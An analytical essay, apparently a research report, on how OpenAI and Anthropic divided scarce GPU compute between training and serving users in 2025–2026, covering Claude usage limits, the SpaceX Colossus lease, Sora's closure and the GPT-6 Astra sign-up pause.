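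*Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman also said at the dinner, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", and gave a lack of capacity as the reason. He was talking about the chips needed to run a model for hundreds of millions of people, so his remark doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI rationed its users to protect training. OpenAI had already trained one model, GPT-4.5, that was too expensive to offer widely. Altman did not name the better models. His claim was also convenient, because many users were disappointed with GPT-5 and he told the same reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

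An October 2025 a16z interview, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, offers better evidence for the protective reading. Altman said that when GPUs are short, OpenAI "almost always" gives them to research over products, but that research temporarily gives some up when a new feature goes viral, as it had in March for the image generator. GPT-4.5 fits the general rule. The cluster that trained it had probably finished months earlier, yet Plus subscribers waited for new chips. OpenAI could presumably have borrowed enough GPUs from research to spare them the six-day wait, although it may have decided that so short a wait wasn't worth the trouble.

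For GPT-5, the simpler explanation is that the chips used for serving had reached capacity. API traffic had doubled and far more people were using reasoning, which was enough to cause a shortage regardless of how much computing power research used. Altman told reporters that most of what OpenAI was now building was for serving, and the company was raising its subscribers' limits. Neither fact suggests that it was restricting users to free up computing power for training.

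The two readings are more compatible than they seem, though, because OpenAI decides how many of its GPUs serve users. If research keeps its chips by default, OpenAI can truthfully say that it is out of GPUs while a large part of its fleet runs experiments. It would be protecting research in a stronger sense only if it considered moving those chips to users and refused, and it has not described any such decision for August 2025. GPT-5 was also the kind of launch for which Altman's rule makes an exception, so research may even have lost chips that month.

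## Anthropic, July 2025 to May 2026: usage limits and a rented data centre

Anthropic does not appear to have published an order of priority like Altman's, so outsiders have mostly had to infer its choices from the usage limits it sets for Claude subscribers. It changed those limits at least seven times between August 2025 and September 2026. During that period, it rented an entire data centre from a competitor and raised the limits on the day it announced the deal, before all the chips were available.

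### A five-hour allowance and a weekly one

Most of the changes concerned Claude Code, a tool that writes and tests software with little supervision. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for it, so heavy use takes up more of Anthropic's compute without bringing in more money. Until August 2025 the main limit was an allowance that reset every five hours, and subscribers who used it up had to wait for the reset.

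That works well enough for people who stop in the evening. A week contains almost 34 five-hour periods. Someone who works eight hours a day from Monday to Friday needs about ten of them, but a program that runs day and night can use them all and get more than three times as much compute for the same price.

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic said it would add weekly limits from 28 August. In posts that Willison (2025) quoted, the company wrote that some customers were running Claude Code around the clock in the background, and that one had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of usage on a $200 plan. In an e-mail to subscribers, which a Hacker News user posted in full (thebestmoshe, 2025, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*), Anthropic also gave account sharing and the reselling of access as reasons. It estimated that the limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers.

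Anthropic told customers on its $200 Max 20x plan that under the new limits most of them could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4, VentureBeat reported. A week has 168 hours, so a single copy of Claude Code running Sonnet nonstop would never have reached the limit, while one running Opus could have reached it in a day or two. Customers who hit the limit could buy more usage at API prices, so the change was partly a price rise for the heaviest users.

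Five per cent of subscribers can account for a large part of the load. If, hypothetically, each of them used twenty times as much as every other subscriber, they would take just over half the total. Anthropic said how many people the limits would affect but not how much compute it expected to save. It gave a month's notice, which doesn't suggest an emergency, although VentureBeat noted that Claude was having reliability problems at the time and that Anthropic had acknowledged them.

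### Moving demand to quieter hours

By March 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity at certain times of day. According to The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026), demand had jumped partly because people signed up after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, which was feuding with Anthropic. A Super Bowl advertising campaign and several new products had also increased demand.

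Anthropic first tried rewarding off-peak use. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the five-hour allowance except from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, and did not count the extra use against the weekly limit. The offer covered free accounts and the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

On 26 March, while the offer was still running, Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced on X that people on the free, Pro and Max plans would now use up their five-hour allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific on weekdays. Weekly limits stayed the same. He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, but only about 2% of those on Max 20x. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users had been complaining for days without an answer, so Anthropic may have made the change before announcing it.

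Those six hours are morning on the American east coast and afternoon in London, when office workers on both sides of the Atlantic are at their desks. A lab needs enough serving chips for its busiest hours, so many of them are lightly used at other times. Suppose a lab can serve 100 units of demand at any moment.

| | Six busy hours | Other 18 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving capacity | 100 | 100 |
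| Demand at first | 120 | 60 |
| Demand after a sixth of busy-hour use moves | 100 | 67 |

At first the lab has to turn away a sixth of its busy-hour demand, although 40% of its serving capacity is free for the rest of the day. If it can persuade customers to move that sixth to other hours, it can serve everyone without reassigning any chips. The lab only has to change how it counts usage, which it can do or reverse within hours.

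The method works only for jobs that can wait. Shihipar advised people to move heavy background work to quieter hours, but a programmer in London who needs a bug fixed at two in the afternoon can't do that. The AI Economy likened the policy to a power company asking households to use less electricity to avoid a blackout. Anthropic has not said how much use moved, so outsiders can't tell how much the policy eased the shortage.

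The limits also put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. When it tightened them at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026).

### The April dispute over Claude Code

During the same weeks, many programmers thought Claude Code was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was secretly giving them less compute. Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong. On 23 April it published an engineering account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it blamed three changes it had made.

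| In effect in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | A bug repeated the clearing at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had done things |
| 16 to 20 April | Told the model to keep its messages very short | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

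The bug of 26 March also made allowances run out faster. Anthropic normally stores the part of a conversation that its system has already processed, to avoid processing it again. Because the bug kept removing pieces of the conversation, the stored copy no longer matched and the system had to redo the work. The bug appeared the same day Anthropic announced the peak-hour change. For two weeks, the policy, the bug or both could have caused a subscriber's allowance to run out by mid-morning, but Anthropic had told subscribers only about the policy.

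Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the engineering account did not end the speculation about hidden rationing. In its denial, Anthropic said, "We never intentionally degrade our models." It told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", but that the faults in Claude Code had specific technical causes. On 23 April it reset every subscriber's usage limits.

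The suspicion had some basis. All three changes were supposed to cut the text the model produced or the processing it needed. They affected subscribers, who pay a flat price, but not API customers, who pay for every token. Anthropic had found in its own tests that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent, but chose it because answers came faster and allowances lasted longer. The company's denial applies more to the models themselves than to the settings it chooses for them.

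But engineering mistakes probably explain the decline. Secret rationing fits the facts poorly, because Anthropic told users inside the product that the default was lower and let them change it back, and the bug wasted compute instead of saving it. The shortage may still have influenced what the engineers were trying to save, and may have made Anthropic more willing to accept a small loss of quality.

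Anthropic also limited access in other ways that April. It showed some visitors a price list in which the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. Its head of growth said this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, because the way people used the plans had "changed fundamentally". The company offered Mythos, its newest and largest model, only to selected big companies.

Anthropic said it was restricting Mythos because the model's hacking ability made a wide release dangerous. Commentators suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips for a wide release, since Mythos was also more expensive to run. Both could be true, because the security reason would have applied even with plenty of chips, and a small release also put less load on Anthropic's already strained servers.

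OpenAI encouraged the speculation. Its revenue chief wrote in an internal memo, which CNBC obtained, that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, but its Anthropic figure rests mainly on another OpenAI memo, so it isn't independent support. Anthropic's admission that demand had stretched its infrastructure is better evidence of a shortage, as is the downtime of its main services. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that these services had recently been working about 99.1% of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of failures a year.

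### Colossus 1

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The company said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that this would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". If every chip were only as fast as an H100, the deal would have added about 18% to Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The real addition was larger because some of the chips were newer, faster GB200s.

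Anthropic loosened three limits that day:

- It doubled the five-hour allowance for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans and on business plans that charge per user.
- It ended the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code on Pro and Max.
- It raised the API's rate limits for its Opus models.

All of this took effect immediately, although the chips were to arrive over the following weeks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that capacity would increase through May and June, at a reduced fee. By then the deal had grown to include part of a second site, Colossus 2, so the increase took longer than the month Anthropic had first mentioned.

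Anthropic may already have had some of the chips. The site was finished and powered, and SpaceX could have handed over the first part by the day of the announcement. Anthropic also credited the higher limits to its "other recent compute deals". Its agreement with Amazon, for example, was due to bring nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026, and some of that could have been working by May.

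The new limits were also less generous than they looked. Anthropic did not raise the weekly limit on 6 May, so subscribers who normally used their whole weekly allowance could use it faster but got no more in total. Ending the peak-hour reduction mainly helped the roughly 7% of users who had hit a limit because of it. On 13 May, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, but only as a temporary promotion.

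Still, the load must have risen in the busy hours, when Anthropic had been short of computing power. It must have had some spare capacity, accepted the risk of slow service for a few weeks, or taken chips from research until the new ones arrived. It has not said which. A lab that knows new chips are coming can use up a reserve it would otherwise keep for emergencies, so the date it raises a limit does not reliably show when the new chips come into use.

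The announcement date also doesn't show when preparations began. Musk wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's team before agreeing to the lease, and neither company has said when the talks started or when Anthropic's engineers first got access. The large site was already built, and the plan was to have it in full use within a month of the announcement. The time from Anthropic's decision to look for more chips to full use was longer, possibly much longer.

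### Why SpaceX could give up the site

SpaceX was an unlikely company to rent Anthropic a data centre, because the two had competed directly since February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the lease "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", because a lab that wants to keep making frontier models needs all the chips it has.

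Musk's explanation was that his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. SpaceX's share filing, which Willison (2026) quoted, partly supports him, since it lists Colossus 2 as the site where the next model, Grok 5, was being trained. The filing also describes the lease as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

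Bloomberg found a less flattering reason for the rental, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. The site contained at least three kinds of Nvidia chip. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange results, so slow connections or slower chips can hold up all the others. Serving users suffers much less from this because each copy of a model can run on its own small group of identical chips. Colossus 1 could therefore suit Anthropic well, even though it had disappointed SpaceX as part of a training cluster.

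Both accounts could be right, since difficulties at Colossus 1 would have been a good reason to move training elsewhere. In both, SpaceX was no longer using the site for its most important training. Neither company has said how many of the 220,000 GPUs were idle in early May and how many were still running Grok for its users.

In this case, chips moved from training another company's models to serving Anthropic's users. Anthropic did not have to take computing power from its own researchers, and Tom Brown, its head of compute, said the capacity would go mainly to serving subscribers.

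Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November 2026 SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from these rentals, while Musk sidelined some of the company's own AI projects, such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine. Unused chips can explain the first lease, but by the autumn SpaceX was giving these customers priority over some of its own products.

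### The price of getting chips quickly

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites by June. That comes to roughly $3,850 per GPU each month, or a little over $5 an hour.

The agreement gave Anthropic a lot of serving capacity within weeks, but SpaceX, a competitor, could withdraw it well before the three-year term ended. After the first three months, either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment, and SpaceX told the American financial regulator that it could easily pass the chips to other customers or use them for its own models.

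Later amendments made the arrangement larger and somewhat more binding. According to Anthropic's share filing of October 2026, the company had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived in December. Neither side could give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another.

The rent had a visible effect on Anthropic's accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second, according to Sacra. Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the same quarter. The two sums are probably the same money, in which case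 the SpaceX rent made up about half of the $9.86 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

### Limits after the deal

Anthropic began to tighten some limits again within days. On 14 May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that the company was restoring support for outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which can use a subscription far more intensively than a person would. Their use would now come out of a separate monthly credit, so the deal with SpaceX had not brought back unlimited use at a fixed price for people who relied on these tools.

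The 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits lasted much longer than Anthropic had planned. By July, Anthropic had extended it to 19 August, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), and the company later extended it again. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* counts four extensions, but paddo's *The Raise That Is a Cut* (2026) counts four end dates, which would mean three extensions.

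On 29 August Anthropic announced that from 14 September it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits by 25%. In the same thread, quoted by Reece (2026), it said this was a 17% reduction from what people currently had. Both figures are correct because the first compares the new limit with the standard limit before 13 May and the second compares it with the summer limit. If the standard limit was 100 before 13 May, it was 150 over the summer and 125 from mid-September, which is about 17% below the summer level.

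Anthropic didn't explain the cut in that announcement or mention a shortage. Its compute bill was growing at the time, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.86 billion in the third. Demand may have grown faster than the new capacity, or Anthropic may have decided that the summer's allowance was too generous for the price. It could also have given some of the new chips to researchers. Subscribers would have seen the same limit in each case.

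### Whether Anthropic was protecting its training

No public source shows that Anthropic limited usage to protect a training run. The company attributed the limits to heavy users, rule-breaking and peak-hour demand, and did not mention research.

The closest thing to reporting on how Anthropic splits computing power between training and users is one sentence in an April 2026 Axios article. Citing a source familiar with the matter, Axios reported that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If "peak hours" means the hours when most people use Claude, some training gives way to users when the servers are busiest. But the phrase could also refer to electricity prices, the source was anonymous, and the sentence gives no number of chips.

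The March limits are reasonably consistent with this report. Anthropic doubled allowances for most of the week while restricting them in the busy hours, so it evidently had spare serving capacity at other times. It would have been odd to offer so much if it had permanently moved a large block of chips from users to a training run. But a lab that keeps a fixed share of its chips for research would also run short only when demand peaks, so researchers may still have had plenty of compute while users were waiting.

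Anthropic had a large pool of research compute in the year before the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion on training and other research compute and $2.7 billion on serving users, a split of 60% to 40%. The research figure comes from reporting by The Information. Epoch AI derived the serving figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, by assuming that the rest of the revenue went on running the models. If the split was still 60 to 40 in March 2026, moving a tenth of the research compute to users would have raised serving capacity by 15%. Anthropic may have decided against this or done it without announcing it.

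Anthropic probably had the means to shift computing power between research and users. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the share filing that Anthropic had spent years building software that assigns work to the different chips it rents from different suppliers. This software also makes Brown's remark about the SpaceX chips less informative than it seems. Even if every SpaceX GPU in Memphis was serving users, research could have gained computing power too, because Anthropic could have given researchers the chips that had been handling those users' requests.

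The shortage may have had more to do with how much compute Anthropic bought than with how it divided that compute between research and users. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had signalled he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much compute and ruin the company's margins. Annualised revenue then more than tripled in about four months, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion. If Anthropic had bought cautiously, expecting much slower growth, it would have run short even without giving researchers a larger share.

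The published figures from Anthropic's share filing combine training and serving, so they don't show how the split between the two changed in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that single total for the first half of the year, which includes the March limits, the April dispute and the first weeks at Colossus 1.

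## Sora, 2025 to 2026: closing a product to free its chips

In March 2026, while Anthropic was restricting Claude at peak hours, OpenAI decided to close Sora, an app for making short videos that it had launched less than six months earlier. It announced the decision on 24 March. The year before, OpenAI had temporarily moved chips from research to its image generator, but it intended the Sora closure to be permanent. The decision also covered research, because a video app needs new video models as well as chips to run them.

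### From generous limits to six videos a day

OpenAI released the Sora app in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025, by invitation only. Its launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), promised free use with generous limits, "subject to compute constraints". The company's only plan for making money from the app was to charge for extra videos if demand exceeded the available compute.

A month later, on 30 October, OpenAI began selling ten extra videos for $4 on top of the 30 that users could make free each day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4* (2025). Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable" and said OpenAI would eventually have to cut the free allowance to have enough GPUs for more users. At $4 for ten, the full free allowance was worth $12 a day, so two days of it were worth $24, more than a month of ChatGPT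 Plus.

On 28 November Peebles cut free users' allowance to six videos a day and wrote that "our gpus are melting", much as Altman had in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro* (2025) reported that paying subscribers kept their limits. Notebookcheck pointed out that Peebles, unlike OpenAI on earlier occasions, did not call the cap temporary.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Free videos a day |
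|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Launched the app | No figure published |
| 30 October 2025 | Began selling extra videos | 30 |
| 28 November 2025 | Cut the free allowance, citing GPUs | 6 |
| 24 March 2026 | Announced the closure | About 5 |
| 26 April 2026 | Closed the app and website | None |
| 24 September 2026 | Date set for closing the API | None |

The March allowance comes from *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and the two closing dates from OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

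### Why video takes so many chips

Sora's developers discussed its "space-time tokens" in the Sequoia Capital podcast *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. Each token represents a small part of the picture over a short stretch of time. A text model produces its tokens one after another, whereas Sora started with random noise for the whole clip and refined it in many passes, a method called diffusion. In each pass, the model had to relate the tokens to one another so that a person who walked behind a tree would look the same when they reappeared. Doubling a clip's length doubles the number of tokens and roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare.

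A single clip took minutes to make. OpenAI charged $0.40 for each extra video, almost six times the $0.07 it had charged developers for a medium-quality image. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate assumed earlier for images, $0.40 would pay for 576 seconds, or nearly ten minutes, on one GPU. Each video could have taken more GPU time than that if OpenAI was selling videos at a loss.

### A different branch of technology

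Brockman explained the closure to Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series and said pursuing both would be very hard for OpenAI while compute was limited. He said the company's top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for people, and that it did not have enough compute even for those two.

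Sora was a separate branch from GPT, so it needed its own chips. GPUs loaded with a video model can't serve ChatGPT users at the same time, so OpenAI had to keep enough of them ready for Sora's busiest hours. Sora also needed its own training runs and experiments, which did little to improve GPT. Brockman said OpenAI kept image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture, so the company can develop it with the same core technology as text and speech.

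Sora research had already caused resentment inside OpenAI. Jin and Toonkel (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* that researchers could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each group had. Some were surprised by Sora's share, since video tools neither earned much nor improved the language models. According to The Information, employees had complained that the app strained the company's computing resources.

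Jin and Toonkel also found that the Sora team had been about to start training a new model for video in ChatGPT. OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled the run. The computing capacity meant for that run may have been the quickest to redirect, because OpenAI did not have to stop a job or shut out a customer. The team continued part of its video research, on simulating the physical world, but now for robotics.

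### A long review and a sudden end

According to Jin and Toonkel, use of Sora had stopped growing by the end of 2025, and executives then began to look at it more critically. They first planned to drop the app but keep selling video through ChatGPT, and later decided to drop video altogether.

Little of this was visible from outside. Seven weeks before the closure, Simo had said Sora was "really nailing creation" (Heath, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, 2026). OpenAI added longer videos and other features to the API on 12 March and an editor to the app on 19 March (TechInformed, 2026). Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement, although Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for Sora. Altman said he had warned Disney's former and new chief executives beforehand.

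The review therefore took months, but the final decision may have taken only days or weeks. Product staff were still adding features in mid-March, which they would hardly have done if they had known the app was about to close.

The Sora app ran for another 33 days after OpenAI announced its closure, and developers had six months to move to something else. OpenAI could have freed some chips earlier as users left, but it had to keep enough to serve those who stayed.

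### Why Sora and not something else

OpenAI publicly attributed Sora's closure to a shortage of computing power. "It's always about compute," Altman said on the Mostly Human podcast, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. A shortage is less embarrassing than a failed product, so his statement alone would not be enough to establish the reason, but the previous autumn's caps and the employees' complaints both support it.

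The shortage explains why OpenAI had to cut something, but the app's low earnings better explain why it chose Sora. Users spent about $540,000 in the app in December and $367,000 in January, according to estimates by the research firm Appfigures that MEXC republished. These sums leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, which brought in most of Sora's revenue. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many subscribers would have paid for ChatGPT without Sora.

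The best-known figure for Sora's finances, a loss of about $1 million a day, comes from one unnamed person whom Jin and Toonkel describe only as familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* repeats the number as the app's cost, but a loss is cost minus revenue. Jin and Toonkel don't report whether the loss includes spending on research or staff.

Even if the entire loss of $1 million a day went to GPUs at $2.50 an hour, it would pay for only about 16,700 running around the clock, or about 1% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Over a year, the loss would total $365 million, or 2% of OpenAI's cloud compute spending for 2025. Freeing that many GPUs would have been useful, but it would not have ended a general shortage. If Sora did use far too many chips, as the Journal reported, either the loss was larger than the newspaper's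 source believed or much of the computing went to training and experiments that the figure left out.

Weak use is an awkward explanation for the closure because, although it made Sora less worth keeping, it also meant that closing the app would free fewer chips. Similarweb, which measures traffic to apps and websites, estimated that Sora had about a million users at its peak and fewer than 500,000 some months later. Appfigures put downloads at 3.33 million in November and about 1.2 million in January. These figures don't measure demand alone, because OpenAI had cut the free allowance by 80% at the end of November, just before downloads began to fall, and the cut may have driven some people away.

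OpenAI closed the API as well as the free app, and dropped video from its plans for ChatGPT. Unpaid use alone doesn't explain this, because OpenAI could have closed the free app and kept its paying customers. Brockman's argument explains it best: even a small, paid video service would have needed new video models to stay competitive. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) cites industry sources who said Sora was already behind its rivals.

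Simo's campaign for focus probably had more to do with the timing. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told staff that month, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sora decision is all about AI compute* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and trailed Anthropic in selling coding tools to businesses. The company also wanted to concentrate its staff, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted, and extra chips would not have achieved that. Simo had been praising Sora in early February, so she can't have been motivated by a long-standing dislike of the product.

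Altman gave another reason in the podcast interview, saying that Sora would have needed addictive features to succeed commercially and that OpenAI did not want to add them (Çelebi, 2026, *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*). This explanation is flattering to OpenAI, but it may be true. It is also broadly consistent with the revenue explanation, since Sora without such features earned too little for the chips it used.

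### Where the chips went

OpenAI had just finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model code-named Spud. Altman told staff that winding down Sora would free computing resources to run Spud, according to a report in The Information that Parekh quotes in *AI*. Jin and Toonkel write that OpenAI needed the chips for the coding and business tools that would use the new model. The main one was Codex, its coding tool, where former Sora users could spend their leftover credits.

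The chips that had been serving Sora were mostly supposed to move from one group of customers to another, rather than from research to users as in March 2025. Researchers outside the Sora team may also have gained computing power, since the cancelled video run left capacity that OpenAI could use for GPT experiments. Altman said on the podcast that OpenAI had to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies". It's unclear from this whether research or customers would get more of it, because an automated researcher could be a product for customers, a tool for OpenAI's own research, or both.

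These were all statements of intent. OpenAI does not appear to have said afterwards how many GPUs it recovered, when it put them to new use or which teams got them. The timing suggests that Spud's first users depended partly on other chips. Altman expected a strong model within "a few weeks" of 24 March, but Sora's app ran until 26 April and its API for months after that.

The closure may not be permanent. Altman compared it to OpenAI stopping its robotics work and several other projects to concentrate on GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. OpenAI has since resumed robotics, and Sora's researchers now work on it. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company also planned to bring back the video model.

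## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: sign-ups closed, then training paused

OpenAI took months to decide to close Sora, but it had about a week to react in September 2026, when demand for GPT-6 Astra outgrew its serving capacity. It stopped selling its $200 ChatGPT plan to new customers. Ten days later, it paused training of its most capable models for safety reasons. For more than a week, OpenAI was turning customers away for lack of chips while some of its research chips were not being used for their usual work. If such chips can easily be moved to serving, users might have noticed the extra capacity.

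### From launch to closure in a week

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and API developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI started with a handful of enterprise customers to give itself time to add computing capacity. OpenAI may also have started small because that makes misuse easier to spot. Its researchers had rated Astra a critical cybersecurity risk in August, according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026).

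The extra time did not last long. Paying users began to get Astra within days, and on 9 September Sottiaux called the demand "unprecedented" and warned that OpenAI might have to pause new Pro subscriptions. The next day OpenAI stopped new sign-ups and upgrades to the $200 plan.

OpenAI had not finished the rollout by then. 凤凰网's *Astra需求激增，OpenAI暂停Pro新用户订阅* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, still described it as gradual on 11 September. It added that OpenAI had not said when it would reopen the plan or how many people were signing up each day, so outsiders could not judge the size of the surge.

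Sottiaux also wrote on 9 September that the company was "pulling all the levers possible". He didn't say what they were, but they presumably included borrowing chips from research, as OpenAI had done for its image generator.

Labs can also get more work out of the same chips. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), published the day before Sottiaux's warning, that better software had cut the cost of serving by 20%, which lets the same money pay for 25% more use. That gain is substantial, but it would not cover a doubling of demand like the one the API had after GPT-5. Friar also described Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own for serving, which the company planned to start installing by the end of the year, too late for Astra's first weeks.

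### Why OpenAI closed the $200 plan

The $200 plan allowed 20 times as much use as the $20 Plus plan for ten times the price. If everyone used their full allowance, OpenAI would save as much capacity by refusing one new $200 subscriber as by refusing 20 new Plus subscribers, and would lose half as much revenue. People who pay for the largest allowance are also more likely to use it. Sottiaux called the closure "the smallest step" that would let OpenAI keep access as broad as possible.

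New customers could still get Astra by buying a $100 version of Pro (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). OpenAI also kept selling Plus and API access. A year earlier, the company had put new API demand last in its order of priority for GPT-5. This time it closed sign-ups for a subscription and left the API open, which makes commercial sense because API customers pay for every token and subscribers don't. In November 2023, OpenAI had to close sign-ups for Plus, then its only paid plan for individuals.

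Closing the plan to new subscribers could slow the growth of demand but not reduce the existing load. Existing subscribers kept their allowances and could use Astra more each day as they found new work for it. Some of the people OpenAI turned away probably bought the $100 plan or used the API instead. OpenAI must therefore have either had nearly enough computing power already or expected other measures to make up the shortfall.

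### Why operating a computer takes so much capacity

Developers normally have to build a connection between an AI model and a program it works with. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Astra can instead use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. Models that do this generally receive a screenshot, decide what to do, click or type, then receive a new screenshot and repeat. Each round uses more GPU time, and one task can take dozens of rounds.

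Suppose a task takes 50 rounds, each picture counts as 1,500 tokens, and the model writes 300 tokens per round as it reasons and acts. The table compares this task with a short chat question. All the numbers are assumptions.

| | One chat answer | One 50-round computer task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | 500 | 15,000 |
| New tokens it has to read | 200 | 75,000 |
| Tokens it reads if it processes the whole history again every round | 200 | 2.28 million |

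The task requires 30 times as much writing as the answer, and far more reading. Storing the processed history, as Anthropic does for Claude Code, avoids most of the repeated reading but takes up memory. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, how fast a task uses up an allowance depends partly on reasoning, tool use, the amount of context and how much of that context the system has stored.

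Someone chatting with a model also spends time reading each answer, and the GPUs can work for other people while they read. A model that operates a computer can start its next step as soon as it finishes the last one, and its user can leave it running for hours. It would soon use up a small allowance, but with 20 times the Plus allowance it could run for much longer.

### The August pause

OpenAI had already paused some training before it released Astra, because it wanted stronger safeguards against its models doing harm during development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind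 was still on hold, as were a significant number of other workloads that first had to be moved to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

Chips used for reinforcement learning should be among the easier ones to shift temporarily to users, since much of their work is running the model to produce its attempts, which resembles serving. OpenAI also raised its limits for Codex users in August, according to the TechCrunch report that 凤凰网 summarised. If chips had moved from research to users, we would expect less training and higher limits in the same month. But OpenAI did not connect the two, and a lab can also raise limits because of new chips, better software or stronger competition.

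Safety work may have taken some of the freed capacity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in Time, reported that the company had shifted resources towards it. Deutscher reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models needed about 20% as much infrastructure as the work it monitored.

As far as outsiders could tell, research had not fully returned to normal when OpenAI closed sign-ups for the $200 plan. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had paused some training runs and slowed parts of its work on frontier models. If the chips for the largest planned run were idle and could have run Astra, OpenAI could have used them to serve customers instead of turning them away.

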